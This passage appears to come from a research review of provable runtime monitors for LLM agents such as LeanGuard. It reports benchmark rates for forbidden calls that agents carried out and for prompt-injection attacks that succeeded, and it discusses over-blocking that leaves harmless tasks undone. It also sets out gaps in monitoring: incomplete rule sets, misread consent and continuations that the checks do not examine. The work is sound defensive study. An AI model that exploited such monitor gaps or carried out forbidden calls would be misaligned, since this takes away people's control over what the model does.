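| $\tau^2$-bench: forbidden calls carried out | at least 33 | 0 |
| $\tau^2$-bench: tasks completed | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| DTap: direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| DTap: indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| DTap: harmless tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

The zero in the first row follows almost by definition, because the same rules decide what counts as forbidden and what LeanGuard blocks. The largest of the five models also judged the episodes against the benchmark's full written policy, and found violations in 9.7 percent of episodes without LeanGuard and 6.5 percent with it. The model made mistakes as a judge, and some of the episodes were its own, so these figures only roughly indicate what a correct proof can miss when its set of rules is incomplete.

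The last row shows a strict configuration in which agents could read data but not change it. In telecoms, where harmless tasks rarely required changes, the completion rate stayed at about 75 percent while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1 to 2.4 percent.

LeanGuard cannot stop harm in the text of a reply. Attacks of this kind succeeded in 30.2 percent of the customer-service and travel episodes with LeanGuard and in 41.0 percent without it.

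Like ReGuard, LeanGuard can search for a safe replacement for a denied call. For 88 of 252 calls denied because of a wrong value, such as a refund to the wrong payment method, the search found an edited call and proved that the rules allowed it. This usually took about two milliseconds. Sankar and colleagues ran the search only on recorded episodes, so no agent has yet received these repairs.

### What the monitor can observe

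LeanGuard takes its facts from the company's database, not from the conversation, so a planted note claiming that the customer has approved a payment has no effect. But the proof does not cover how a customer's free-form reply becomes a record of consent. In the experiments, another language model did this conversion, sometimes incorrectly.

Baheri and Wei's guarantee requires that their few facts capture everything in the transcript that affects what happens next. They check this by testing whether earlier states still help predict the next one. When they deliberately left out whether the user had confirmed, the test detected a problem in four of the seven cases it could examine. They stress that passing the test does not prove the facts are complete, since the test can only reveal that one is missing.

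Bajcsy and Fisac rely on the AI's learned representation to represent all the possible worlds. The aircraft monitor that allowed for altered camera images had proven bounds on its information state, but a language model's representation has none, so it may leave out the true state.

### Where catastrophe begins

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) describes an assistant that must not transfer more than a set amount to anyone in a day and must send nothing after the user revokes its access. A program can check both limits exactly. The assistant also must not email personal information to unapproved recipients, but only a fallible judge can decide what counts as personal information. The designer therefore has to choose between missing more violations and blocking more harmless emails.

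For text in general, *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that a program can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if an algorithm can decide which outputs break the policy. Blocking every doubtful output avoids missed violations, but the paper points out that withholding permitted information may keep someone from recognising a danger.

Harm in a conversation can also build up gradually. *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI* (2026) links it to stages that a relationship reaches over many messages. In its tests, a policy of always being helpful led to harm in 99.8 percent of cases. A filter that checked only the current message reduced this to 2.7 percent but lowered the helpfulness score from 1.0 to about 0.67.

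Bajcsy and Fisac suggest four sources for the boundary: rules set by society and built in by designers, common sense learned from data, direct feedback from the user, and needs the AI infers from the user's behaviour. The last two could cover a severe allergy or a distressing topic that no general rule mentions. Pandya and colleagues chose harms with obvious measures, namely distance and money, and say that how to specify safety for AI systems is an open area of research.

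### Bounding what people do

Engineers can measure the strongest gust an aircraft is likely to meet, but nobody has a comparable figure for human behaviour. If the adversary may choose anything a person could do, almost any advice might lead to harm, and the AI could say little that is useful. Bajcsy and Fisac propose using language models to generate varied but plausible human responses. The limits on the adversary would then depend on how well those models represent unusual people.

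They accept that, for the foreseeable future, this will probably allow only statistical assurances, which leave room for very unlikely events with severe consequences. They also warn that someone could misuse a system that plans around human reactions to manipulate people.

The number of possible texts is another obstacle. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that the continuations of a prompt multiply with every token. The model behind ReGuard has 128,256 tokens available, so there are about $10^{51}$ possible sequences of ten tokens. The paper's method follows only the more likely ones, so it may miss an unlikely continuation that an opponent could find.

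Baheri and Wei avoid this by grouping tool calls into a short list of types. The designer must still list every possible result of each type, and the guarantee fails if any result is missing.

### When blocking does harm

Baheri and Wei assume that HALT is safe from every state where harm has not already occurred. In his basic theorem, Ray similarly assumes that a blocked call has no outside effect. He adds that when a block's delays or side effects change what the agent does later, the designer has to model them too.

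Neither assumption suits an agent in the middle of a task. Suppose an agent cancels a customer's flight and the monitor then blocks the purchase of the replacement. The customer is stranded, even though the monitor permitted every call that was executed. If being stranded counts as a catastrophe, the monitor must look ahead and block the cancellation until it has confirmed that the purchase can go through. An aircraft's monitor keeps a verified way back for the same reason.

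Retrying can also cause damage. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that receives no clear answer from a service and repeats its request, creating a duplicate. To avoid this, LeanGuard records each call before it runs and blocks a single-use operation from running again while its outcome is unknown.

Even when a block does no direct harm, the agent may not recover from it. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested a guardrail that intercepted up to 94 percent of non-compliant actions. In most settings, however, agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks without a violation. After a block, agents completed the task at most 21 percent of the time. With LeanGuard's explanations, agents met the missing requirement and carried out 9.1 percent of denied actions, compared with 5.5 percent after a refusal without an explanation. Many of the other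 denied actions should never have gone ahead, so even a perfect agent would score below 100 percent.

Blocking an agent's calls can also help it complete its task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports higher task success when a guardrail blocks calls that would have silently corrupted the records an agent was working on.
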